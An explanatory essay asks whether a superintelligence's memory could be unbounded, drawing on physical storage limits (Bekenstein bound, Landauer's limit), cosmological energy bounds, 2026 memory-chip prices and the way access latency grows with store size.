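# Would a superintelligence's memory be unbounded? Storage, wiring and the speed of large minds

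## The question and the argument behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His definition allows it to run on one computer, a network of them, or even cultured brain tissue. Most writers assume digital hardware, which seems to remove any limit on memory. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, but a computer's owner can add another disk when it runs out of room. If the owner can do this as often as he likes, a superintelligence could eventually remember everything it ever came across.

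Whether that follows is a question of physics and engineering as much as of AI. The answer depends on how much information fits into matter, how long signals take to cross a machine, and what a thinking system can do with information it has stored but not yet read.

### The case for unlimited memory

The third chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Bostrom wrote that a brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion nerve cells and that skull volume and energy supply keep it from having many more, whereas computer hardware is "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits". Supercomputers already fill warehouses, and cables can connect them to more capacity elsewhere. People can keep only four or five items in mind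 at once, and he cited an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a cheap smartphone. He concluded that a machine brain could store vastly more information than a human brain and retrieve it vastly faster.

The second half of that conclusion does not follow from the first. Bostrom knew that signals take longer to travel farther, since the same list compares how large a brain and an electronic system could each become under the same signal delay. But he counted this as an advantage of machines, because their signals are much faster, and did not ask how the delay would affect a machine that kept growing. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) drew the same contrast between software, which can move to bigger hardware, and people, who cannot drastically upgrade their brains.

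Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a winner of the Turing Award, made a more sweeping version of the argument earlier, in an October 2000 talk. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's website published it the following February as *Infinite Memory and Bandwidth* (2001). A hundred dollars then bought thirty gigabytes of disk storage, and disk density was doubling every year, so Reddy projected that the same money would buy thirty terabytes by 2010 and thirty petabytes by 2020. He called this "essentially an infinite amount of memory for all practical purposes", because a recording of everything a person ever says would fill less than one percent of a petabyte. In 2020 a hundred dollars actually bought a disk of a few terabytes, thousands of times less than he had projected.

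Memory can stand in for computation, as when programmers store a table of sines instead of calculating each one, and Reddy believed that much human expertise works this way. Chess masters can rebuild most of a position they have seen because they recognise its patterns. The mathematician Ramanujan, hearing that a taxi had the uninteresting number 1729, replied that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, a fact he had evidently found earlier and remembered. Reddy expected people to gain Ramanujan's kind of facility in any subject by having thousands of software agents search enormous stores for them. He did not expect this to produce a superintelligent machine. Both of his examples are of human memory, though, and a chess master does not search a catalogue of positions the way software would have to search the disks Reddy wanted to fill.

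Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a similar hope for AI assistants. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'* (2025), he said his ideal was a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context, tokens being the short pieces of text that language models process. That text would include the user's whole life, and the model would never change. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day for eighty years takes in about 1.5 billion words, so a trillion tokens could hold the words of several hundred such lives. Altman added that nobody could build this yet. In December 2025 he told Big Technology, a newsletter and podcast, that AI would have the "infinite, perfect memory" that no human has. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* also quoted him admitting that memory was "still very crude, very early".

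The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, made the most general claim of all in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. He argued that every hardware limit on a mind is a limit on speed or memory capacity, and that anyone can match any other entity in the universe on both by adding hardware. He was talking about human brains, which he thinks could use whatever technology makes a computer faster. Patel replied that he doubted a brain's memory and speed are so easy to expand, and moved on to other questions.

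### Three meanings of "unbounded"

These writers do not all make the same claim. None of them defends literally infinite memory, which would have no limit. Reddy and Altman both use the word "infinite", but they explain it in terms of what one person says, reads and does.

A memory might instead be finite at every moment but extendable without a fixed limit. Deutsch's and Bostrom's views are both close to this, although Bostrom does set an eventual ceiling when he refers to "very high physical limits".

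"Unbounded" can also mean larger than any need, which is what Reddy meant by "for all practical purposes". But needs grow. Another item on Bostrom's list is memory sharing. A billion copies of one AI program could merge their databases periodically, so that each copy knows everything that any copy learned in the past hour. A billion hours of experience is about 1,400 human lifetimes of eighty years, and the copies would add that much every hour, so they would soon fill a disk that no human being could fill.

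### Bits, delays and places to keep things

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, the amount of information a light switch holds by being on or off. The capacity of a memory is the number of bits it can hold. Engineers describe the speed of access to those bits with two other quantities, latency and bandwidth.

A library shows the difference between capacity, latency and bandwidth. Its capacity is the number of books that fit on the shelves. Its latency is the wait between handing in a request slip and receiving the first book. Its bandwidth is the number of books that reach the desk per hour once the trolleys start arriving. A new wing adds capacity but doesn't shorten the wait, and may well lengthen it because the porter has farther to walk. Bigger trolleys raise the bandwidth without making the first book arrive any sooner.

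Reddy gave an example from computer networks, in which a message and its acknowledgement took about 30 milliseconds to cross the United States and return. At a trillion bits per second, the sender would have put 10¹² × 0.03, or 30 billion, bits on the line before learning whether the first had arrived. A faster line would increase that number without shortening the delay. In the same talk, Reddy proposed some "laws of computation", according to which memory, bandwidth and computation can each make up for a shortage of another, but latency can't be traded in this way.

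Work is parallel when many workers can do it at once, and serial when each step has to wait for the one before. Ten cooks can peel a sack of potatoes in about a tenth of the time that one cook needs, but no number of cooks can mash the potatoes before somebody has boiled them. Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, puts a figure on this. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster by a factor of

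1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

When nine tenths of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors speed it up about 9.9 times, and no number of processors can make it 10 times faster. Sotala noted that extra processors might also let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in each decision, which is something like having a larger working memory.

The brain processes information with neurons, cells that send out brief electrical pulses when enough other cells have prompted them. A fibre called an axon carries a neuron's pulses to other cells, and the junction where one neuron acts on the next is called a synapse. Learning strengthens or weakens synapses.

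A language model has no biological neurons, but it also keeps information in more than one place. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are like what a student remembers after a year of study. Its context is the text available to it while it works, like the papers on the student's desk during an open-book exam. Retrieval searches a separate store and copies the results into the context, much as the student might fetch the right book from a shelf and bring it to her desk.

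Synapses, weights and context are internal memory because the parts that store the information also take part in the thinking. A bookshelf is external memory because someone has to search it and retrieve the information before using it.

### The argument in five premises

We can grant the optimists a good deal and still argue against unlimited memory. The argument below is a reconstruction that joins points mostly made separately by writers on physics, computer hardware, brains and language models. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the limits on planet-sized computers, does bring several of them together.

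1. People, or the AI itself, can add storage for as long as matter, energy and money last.
2. The larger the store, the longer the farthest item takes to reach.
3. Looking something up is not equivalent to having it built into the system that thinks.
4. Built-in memory needs wiring, and the volume of the wiring grows faster than the number of elements that it connects.
5. Longer paths delay signals, so a larger integrated mind takes its serial steps more slowly.

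If all five are true, any information added to the mind has to be stored either outside its thinking parts or inside them. Information in an outside store takes longer to reach as the store grows, and it is less useful than knowledge already built into the mind. Storing information inside the thinking parts requires more wiring, which pushes those parts farther apart and slows the thinking down. Capacity could still grow enormously, but the mind would become slower as it did. An AI that had to think quickly and remember everything would have to give up some of one for the other.

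The section "How much a physical system can store" covers premise 1, and "Why reaching stored information takes longer as the store grows" covers premise 2. "Memory inside a language model: weights and context" and "Memory that has to be looked up" both bear on premise 3. "The space that connections take, in brains and in large machines" gives the evidence on premise 4. Assessing premise 5 requires both "Delays in the hardware that runs AI models" and "Whether a larger mind must think more slowly".

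Premise 2 concerns the farthest item. Most requests can be faster if the most used items are kept close, as when a librarian keeps the most popular books at the desk. Premise 4 is easiest to see in the extreme case where every element has its own link to every other. Ten telephones with a private line between each pair need 45 lines, and twenty need 190. Brains and computers don't link every element to every other, so we have to measure how fast their wiring grows.

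Premise 3 is the one a philosopher is most likely to reject. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the same address in his notebook and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it, and that skin and skull are an arbitrary boundary for the mind. The paper also notes that players of the computer game Tetris, who have to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap, can turn the shape faster on the screen than in their imagination. Turning it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning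 it in the imagination takes about 1,000.

An outside resource can be as good as an inside one, or better, but Clark and Chalmers did not think every store would qualify. They set four conditions, which *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, its information is directly available without difficulty, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he endorsed it at some time in the past. A notebook in the pocket meets these conditions, but a warehouse of disks that takes a long time to search would have difficulty meeting the condition of direct availability. Premise 2 implies that this difficulty increases as the warehouse grows.

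A thinker who relies on lookup also has to know what to look up. Jessy Lin, a founder of Engram, which trains a team's knowledge into a model's weights, argued in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that a thinker who has to recall basic facts before each step cannot get very far. In her view, complex ideas are made from simpler ones that the thinker has already absorbed. Her argument calls for some caution because Engram sells the alternative to lookup, and her co-founder Dan Biderman granted in the same interview that some knowledge should stay outside the model. Still, a doctor who had to look up the meaning of every symptom would be slow, and she would miss connections between symptoms she never thought to look up together. Altman's ideal model is meant to avoid this by keeping everything in the context, where no separate search is necessary, but it would depend on how well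 a model can use a context of that size.

Premise 5 also casts doubt on the expectation that a superintelligence would think much faster than people do. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a rough calculation. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural pulse, an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human. The calculation includes the time transistors take to switch but not the time signals take to travel between them, which increases with the size of the machine.

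How much this matters depends on the word "integrated". A company of ten thousand people knows more than any of its employees, and none of them has to wait for a message to cross the firm before thinking. Bostrom's definition does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. A crowd of AIs that each thought locally and occasionally exchanged reports could spread across a continent without any of them slowing down. Premise 5 applies to a single mind whose next step depends on results from all over its hardware.

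## How much a physical system can store

According to premise 1, storage can grow for as long as matter, energy and money last. Physicists have calculated that the available matter and energy could store a finite but enormous amount. For people buying memory chips in 2026, money was the first of the three limits they reached.

### The Bekenstein bound

A memory holds information by being in one of several distinguishable states. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 states and hold ten bits, and in general a system with *W* states holds log₂*W* bits. In physics, entropy measures the number of states a system can be in, so a limit on an object's entropy also limits its memory.

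In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found such a limit by imagining an object that falls into a black hole. The object's entropy vanishes from the outside world. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the black hole has to gain at least as much as the object had. A black hole's entropy depends on the area of its horizon, the surface from behind which no signal returns. As Bekenstein explains in *Black holes and information theory*, even the gentlest way of lowering in an object of mass *M* and radius *R* enlarges the horizon by at least 8π*GMR*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. The entropy of the hole is its area divided by 4*Għ*/*c*³, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels *G* and leaves 2π*McR*/*ħ*, and the object cannot have had more entropy than that. Writing *E* for its energy *Mc*², and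 dividing by ln 2 to convert the result to bits, gives the Bekenstein bound:

*I* ≤ 2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2).

This comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre.

William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that radiation near the black hole would buoy the object up as it was lowered, which would upset the calculation. Bekenstein answered with a version in which the object simply falls in, which gives the same formula with a larger number in front. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* he answered several proposed counterexamples. One of them, from Don Page, is a sphere divided into *n* layers by metal shells. A photon could be in any layer, so adding shells adds states without requiring the photon to have more energy. Bekenstein replied that the shells' mass must also be counted. With enough metal to keep light from leaking between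 layers, the limit grows at least as fast as *n*⁴, while the photon's entropy grows only as the logarithm of *n*. The *E* in the formula is therefore the energy of the whole device, including its casing. The bound also assumes that the object's own gravity is weak.

Whether the Bekenstein bound limits information in every sense is less settled. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call that reading "folklore rather than established fact", since information has more than one definition. They calculated how much a stationary sender could transmit to an accelerating receiver, who sees only part of space and has to pick the message out of noise caused by the acceleration. Ordinary bits stayed within the bound, and so did qubits, their quantum counterparts. Zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource that can be used to check whether a quantum state is the expected one, exceeded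 it, but not when Hayden and Wang restricted the sender's space and energy as well as the receiver's. A memory is written and read inside one device, so this exception is unlikely to allow extra storage.

Sandberg applied the bound to the solar system and got 3.8 × 10⁸³ bits. But the radius he used, 7.375 × 10⁹ metres, is smaller than Mercury's orbit. Pluto's greatest distance from the Sun is about 7.375 × 10¹² metres, so his radius seems to be a thousand times too small, and the answer should be nearer 4 × 10⁸⁶ bits.

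Either number is far more than matter could store. Under the bound, a hydrogen atom could hold a few million bits. Bekenstein calculated that a compact disc could hold about 10⁴⁰, whereas a real one holds about 10¹⁰. The gap is so wide because *E* includes the energy locked in the mass of the atoms, which a disc does not use. Seth Lloyd, an engineer at MIT who works on quantum computing, imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that did use it. He found in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion and would hold only about 10³¹ bits, a hundred billion times fewer than the bound permits. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, so at one bit per nucleus it would hold a million times fewer bits than Lloyd's computer.

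Another limit, the holographic bound, depends only on the area of a surface drawn around the object. It is looser still for ordinary things, at 10⁶⁸ bits for the compact disc. A warehouse's capacity grows with its volume, and volume grows faster than area, so a big enough warehouse should break the limit. Bekenstein's answer is that it would collapse into a black hole first. A ball with the density of diamond, even if nothing could crush it, would become a black hole at a radius of about 210 million kilometres, or 1.4 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

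### The reachable universe

A store made of many separate pieces would avoid collapse, but its owner could not keep adding pieces forever if the expansion of the universe goes on accelerating as it does now. Galaxies more than roughly 16 or 17 billion light years away are receding so fast that nothing they send out from now on will ever reach us, so their matter can never be collected.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimated how much energy could ever be gathered in one place. They imagined a shell of self-copying machines that spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light, turns matter into radiation and beams it home. Machines more than halfway to the horizon can't send any energy back. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, and the expansion of the universe stretches the returning light so much that only an eighth of its energy arrives. The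 total collected is therefore 1/64 of the energy in matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

Processing a bit in a noisy environment takes a minimum amount of energy, which falls with the temperature. In an accelerating universe, the temperature levels off at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin instead of falling to zero. Dividing the available energy by the minimum needed per bit at that temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the entire future. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, it would reach this limit in about 600 years.

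Their calculation treats dark energy, which drives the acceleration, as constant. The limit would be much lower if dark energy strengthened over time, and there might be no such limit if it faded away. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* cites a separate estimate by the physicist Raphael Bousso, who put the number of bits accessible to any one experiment at roughly 10¹²².

The universe today could hold much less. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimated that all the matter and energy in the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, using every degree of freedom of every particle. Including gravity raises the estimate to 10¹²⁰ bits, but nobody has a complete quantum theory of gravity to check it against. Storing one bit per proton or neutron would give about 10⁸⁰ bits.

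A mind with a fixed number of bits has a fixed number of possible states, so if it lives for ever it must eventually return to a state it has been in before. Sandberg raises this as a problem for the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined life surviving for ever in a cooling universe by working more and more slowly, but did not assume that it would spread beyond a finite region. To avoid repeating itself, such life would need a memory that kept growing, though only very slowly. For example, a clock that counts its own ticks needs just one more bit each time the count doubles. In the universe that Krauss and Starkman describe, even this clock would eventually run out of memory.

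### What matter can hold

In a memory that someone could build and read, the atoms have to stay in place. K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed storing data along a chain molecule like polyethylene, where a hydrogen or fluorine atom on a given carbon atom would stand for 0 or 1. Allowing for packing and the machinery that reads the chain, he estimated about ten atoms per bit, which Sandberg converts to about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. That estimate is on the cautious side, since a cubic centimetre of diamond has about 1.8 × 10²³ atoms. It is also plausible, since DNA stores a bit in about 32 atoms.

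Denser matter exists in white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, where a cubic centimetre can weigh a tonne. Carbon has two stable forms, carbon-12 and carbon-13, and a lattice of the two could encode data. At that density, a cubic centimetre contains about 5 × 10²⁸ nuclei, which Sandberg rounds up to 10²⁹ bits, at least ten million times the molecular figure. For processing the data, he suggests only that the nuclei might pass signals through their spins.

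Gravity limits the size of a solid store long before the store is massive enough to become a black hole. The deeper layers carry the weight of everything above them, and in a large enough store that weight breaks their chemical bonds. Sandberg estimated the breaking pressure by dividing the energy of a bond in diamond, 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, by the cube of its length, 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. This gives 1.6 × 10¹¹ pascals, or 1.6 million atmospheres. The pressure at the centre of a ball of uniform density *ρ* and radius *R* is 2π*Gρ*²*R*²/3. For diamond, this reaches the breaking pressure at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, roughly one and a half times the Earth's. Sandberg acknowledges that the estimate is rough, but the arithmetic is correct.

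A ball of that size would have a mass of 1.4 × 10²⁵ kilograms, more than twice the Earth's, and at Drexler's density it would hold about 2 × 10⁴⁹ bits. Halving the density would double the maximum radius and quadruple the maximum mass, so the total capacity would rise even though each cubic centimetre would hold less. The builders could also put several balls in orbit around one another. Sandberg estimates that the solar system contains 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of matter outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, which is enough for about twelve of these balls, or some 2.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits.

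### Keeping bits and erasing them

In principle, a memory needs no power to keep what it holds, just as an inscription on a stone needs none, but erasing information can produce heat. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The laws of physics never merge two states of the world into one, so the information about the bit's earlier value has to go somewhere. Lloyd explains that it may simply move to another bit. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that the heat is at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 per erased bit, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

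Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by using only steps that it could run backwards. But heat and cosmic rays still flip bits, and correcting these errors is a form of erasure because it turns several possible wrong states into the one right state. Designers can make errors rarer by giving each bit a deeper energy well, so that flipping it takes more energy. The chance that heat flips a bit is proportional to e^(−*E*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*), where *E* here is the depth of the well, so it shrinks very fast as the well gets deeper. Deeper wells protect less against cosmic rays, so a large store would need shielding from them.

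Landauer's limit severely restricts how often the diamond ball could overwrite its memory. With its surface at room temperature, the ball could radiate about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ watts. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the ball could erase at most about 2 × 10³⁸ bits a second. At that rate, overwriting all 2 × 10⁴⁹ bits of its memory would take about 3,200 years.

*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* reaches a similar conclusion by starting from processors. A ball's heat production grows with its volume, but it cools only through its surface, so its radius can be at most 3*σT*⁴/*P*, where *P* is the heat produced per cubic metre and *σ* is the constant that relates temperature *T* to radiated heat. A ball producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a figure assumed from present processors, could be no more than 29 centimetres in radius even if it glowed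 at 3,600 kelvin. With the heat output of brain tissue, it could reach two kilometres. Coolant pipes would help but take up room that memory could use. The essay concludes that any planet-sized system would have to be either reversible or "mostly passive storage rather than processing".

### Memory chips in 2026

Present hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. In *The Future of Memory*, Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that moving one bit between a processor and ordinary memory modules on a circuit board takes about 10⁻¹¹ joules, over three billion times the energy needed to erase it at the limit. They also report that memory prices have stopped falling after a long decline.

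The paper covers two kinds of chip. SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, stores each bit in a pair of circuits that have to match closely. Its transistors are now so close to the size of atoms that manufacturers can't make them alike enough to shrink the cells further. DRAM, a computer's main working memory, stores each bit as charge in a tall, narrow capacitor. Manufacturers can still make DRAM cells smaller, but etching the capacitors costs so much that the price per byte has been flat for over a decade. Stacking the cells in three dimensions may increase density, but nobody yet knows what it will cost. Around 2000, Lloyd noted that the area taken by a bit had shrunk a hundred-million-fold in fifty years, and he thought a similar improvement over the next fifty was conceivable. Halfway through that period, further gains have become expensive.

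Then demand from AI data centres pushed prices up. In August 2026 the market research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory would take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending that year and 68 percent in 2027. Those figures include both DRAM and NAND flash, the slower kind of chip that keeps its data without power. In September, Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, still expected the shortage to get worse, as manufacturers committed more of their output to long-term contracts. In late November the average American price of a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current DRAM for personal computers, was about $675, or $21 a gigabyte, and rising, according to Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026).

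By then TrendForce had become less alarmed. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports its forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices would rise 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026, followed by smaller rises through 2027 totaling 8 to 31 percent. A week later TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for flash. It expected DRAM to stay scarce but flash to be oversupplied. 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* (2026) reports that this was partly because Chinese cloud companies could not get enough AI chips and so ordered fewer of the drives that would have gone with them.

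TrendForce's main scenario has DRAM contract prices falling from the first quarter of 2028, as new factories open and data centre construction slows. 聯合新聞網's *DRAM漲價潮恐反轉* (2026) also describes a worse scenario for manufacturers, in which prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. The forecast changed so much between August and November that it should be trusted only loosely. Still, shortages of this kind usually end when manufacturers build more factories, and nothing in the 2026 figures suggests a lasting limit on how much memory people can make. The shortage is also in the fast working memory that AI models run in, while flash, which suits a large archive, is getting easier to buy.

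### Putting all the world's data in one place

Lloyd estimated, with a deliberately high guess, that all the world's computers in 2001 held about 10²¹ bits. If capacity has doubled every two years since then, it is now about 6 × 10²⁴ bits, or 720 billion terabytes. That is nearly 90 terabytes for every person alive, which is surely too high. But a tenfold error in the total would change the side of a cube holding that much data by only a factor of about two, so the estimate is good enough for working out the cube's rough size.

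At Drexler's molecular density, all of this data would fit in 1.2 litres. A one-terabyte microSD card, a fair guide to today's chips, measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, so it holds about 5 × 10¹³ bits per cubic centimetre, casing included. Storing the data on a solid stack of these cards would take 120,000 cubic metres, a cube about 50 metres on a side. Erasing it all at Landauer's limit would take 17,000 joules, the food energy in a gram of sugar. At $21 a gigabyte, enough DRAM to hold it would cost about 13,000 times the revenue that TrendForce expects the DRAM industry to earn in 2027.

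So no memory can be infinite. Nor can a memory be extended forever, and how soon it reaches its limit depends on how it grows. A billion copies of an AI, each recording high-definition video around the clock at eight million bits a second, would need nearly 10²⁶ years to fill the diamond ball. But if the world's data kept doubling every two years, it would fill the same ball in about 160 years. Spreading into space would not sustain the doubling for long, because even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, its volume would grow only as the cube of time.

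Reddy's sense of "infinite", more than anyone needs for practical purposes, is the most defensible. The trillion tokens that Altman wants his model to have would take up about four terabytes as plain text, which fits on four microSD cards, so storing them is already easy. A superintelligence that stored only modest amounts of data would never run out of room.

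## Why reaching stored information takes longer as the store grows

A trillion tokens could fit on four microSD cards, and light crosses one card in about a twentieth of a nanosecond (a nanosecond, or ns, is a billionth of a second). In the diamond ball, whose radius is 9,760 kilometres, a request from the centre would need at least 65 milliseconds to reach the surface and return. Premise 2, that the farthest item takes longer to reach as the store grows, is plainly true of these two stores. It is harder to say how fast the delay grows and how often a thinker would face it.

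### Cube roots and square roots

Premise 2 follows from two assumptions: every bit takes up some minimum volume, and no signal travels faster than light. Bilardi, Ekanadham and Pattnaik (2007), in *On Approximating the Ideal Random Access Machine by Physical Machines*, call these the principles of maximum information density and maximum information speed. If a store holds *ρ* bits per cubic metre, a ball of *N* bits has a radius of

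*R* = (3*N* / 4π*ρ*)^(1/3),

and a request from a processor at the centre takes at least 2*R*/*c* to reach the surface and come back. Eight times as many bits double the wait, and a thousand times as many make it ten times longer. The average wait grows just as fast as the longest, because a bit chosen at random lies three quarters of the way out on average.

On a flat chip, the distance to stored bits grows as the square root of the number of bits, so quadrupling the number of bits doubles the wait. Manufacturers can stack chips in layers, but the square root still applies if they then add bits by widening the stack.

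Access time in a ball-shaped store also grows as the square root of the number of bits if the ball's surface area limits how many it can hold. Jaques and Rattew (2023) point out in *QRAM* that a computer's main memory draws power continuously, in proportion to the number of bits, so beyond a certain size the need for cooling lets the number of bits grow only as fast as the surface area. An archive that uses no power between readings avoids this limit, so its access time can grow as the cube root instead.

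*Hard Upper Limit on Memory Latency* (Ignatchenko, 2013) analyses a memory of 2¹⁰⁰ bytes, or about 10³¹ bits, which is over a million times the estimate of all the world's data in the previous section. At one silicon atom per bit, the memory would fill 200 cubic metres. A ball of that size has a radius of about 3.7 metres, so light would take about 25 ns to travel from the centre to the edge and back. Real chips use far more atoms per bit. At 1,000 atoms per bit, the radius would be ten times larger and the delay about 250 ns.

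Ignatchenko greatly overestimated the speed of ordinary memory chips when he concluded that silicon was already close to its hard physical limits. A desktop computer takes about 80 ns to fetch something from 32 gigabytes of main memory, three times as long as light would need in his one-atom-per-bit ball, which holds far more data.

### How long real memory takes

The fast memory on a processor chip consists mostly of caches, which hold copies of recently used data. Main memory is larger and slower, and flash drives and hard disks are larger and slower still. Programs can also fetch data from other machines over a network.

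Algorithmica's *Memory Latency* describes a test called pointer chasing that measures the latency of these stores. The tester fills a block of memory so that each location holds the address of another, in random order, forming one chain that visits every location before it returns to the start. The processor then follows the chain. It cannot start a read until the previous one has finished, because that read supplies the next address, so the total time divided by the number of steps gives the latency. Dividing the time for a million independent reads by a million would give far too short a time for each, because a modern processor looks ahead in its program and starts many reads at once.

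The order has to be random because processors also contain prefetchers, circuits that spot regular patterns of access and fetch data before the program asks for it. The chip designer Arm explains that a prefetcher cannot predict the next address in a random chain. The addresses must also form a single long chain, because a short loop would soon be entirely in the processor's cache. Repeating the test with larger and larger blocks shows the latency rising as the block outgrows each cache. *The MALL is Open* (Tee, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) used pointer chasing to measure the memory of AMD's Instinct processors, which run AI models.

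The table gives round figures for ordinary recent equipment. Individual flash drives and networks can differ from them by a factor of two or more.

| Store | Typical size | Typical latency | How far away light could fetch data from in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level cache | 48 kilobytes | 1 ns | 15 centimetres |
| Last-level cache | 32 megabytes | 10 ns | 1.5 metres |
| Main memory | 32 gigabytes | 80 ns | 12 metres |
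| Flash drive | 2 terabytes | 60 microseconds | 9 kilometres |
| Hard disk | 20 terabytes | 12 milliseconds | 1,800 kilometres |
| Network storage in the same data centre | As large as the owner can afford | 0.5 milliseconds | 75 kilometres |

In *Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that memory access takes time proportional to the cube root of the memory's size, in practice as well as in theory. He compared the cube root with access times for the caches and main memory of an average laptop and found the fit "surprisingly close". But he took those times from a chatbot, introducing them with "Here's GPT's answer", and did not measure them himself, so they are weak evidence for a law about hardware.

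Buterin's conclusion may still be roughly right for those levels. In the table above, main memory is about 670,000 times larger than the first-level cache. The cube root of that is 87, and main memory is 80 times slower. The rule fails at the next level. A flash drive has about 60 times the capacity of main memory, so it should be four times slower, but it is 750 times slower. Buterin left out flash and disks because they also have to keep data without power and cost less per bit.

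Others model access time as growing with the square root of memory size. *Beyond Time Complexity* (2022) found that square-root curves fit the cache latencies of one AMD and one Intel processor design well, up to about two megabytes. But either curve can look convincing over a short range, because there are so few levels of memory to fit and a constant can be adjusted.

Buterin's programming is better evidence that larger stores take longer to access. Some cryptographic calculations run faster if the program computes a table of intermediate results beforehand and looks them up, which is the trade of memory for computation that Reddy recommended. Handling 16 bits of the input at a time instead of 8 halves the number of look-ups, but in Buterin's program it enlarged the table from 128 megabytes to 8 gigabytes. By the cube-root law, each look-up in a table 64 times larger takes four times as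 long, so the program should take about twice as long overall. The smaller table was indeed faster, because it fit in the cache.

### How much of the delay is distance

Main memory usually sits about ten centimetres from the processor. Signals on a circuit board travel at roughly half the speed of light, so the round trip takes about 1.3 ns, less than two percent of the 80 ns access time. The processor spends the rest of the time checking its caches, finding the right location and waiting for the memory chip to detect a tiny electric charge.

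Distance matters more inside the processor, where the wires are so thin that signals move far more slowly than light. Dayo and colleagues note that even within a single piece of silicon, reaching a distant part of a cache takes more time or energy than reaching a near part.

Some of the increase comes from the work of finding an item. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables that are themselves stored in memory. *Scalable String and Suffix Sorting* (2018) reports that access times kept rising for blocks larger than a gigabyte, well after the data had outgrown every cache, because the page tables grow along with the memory. The page tables have three or four levels, and in the worst case the processor's cache lacks the entry it needs at every level of the tables. *The Cost of Address Translation* (2012) also found that the sizes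 and speeds of the caches and main memory could not explain measured random-access times.

With larger pages, the processor needs fewer table entries to cover the same memory. Chips and Cheese, a website that tests processors, uses two-megabyte pages instead of the usual four-kilobyte ones when it wants to measure the latency of the caches alone. The time needed to look up addresses grows slowly as memory grows. One more level of tables typically lets the processor address 512 times as much memory, while the cube-root law would make the distance to the data eight times longer for the same increase.

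Nearly all of a disk's delay is mechanical. A disk that spins 7,200 times a minute takes 8.3 milliseconds per turn, so even after the arm has moved to the right track, the reading head waits an average of 4.2 milliseconds for the data to come around. People accept slower storage because it costs less. Two terabytes could be held in main memory and read at its speed, but at the price of $21 a gigabyte given earlier, that would cost about $42,000, far more than a flash drive of the same size.

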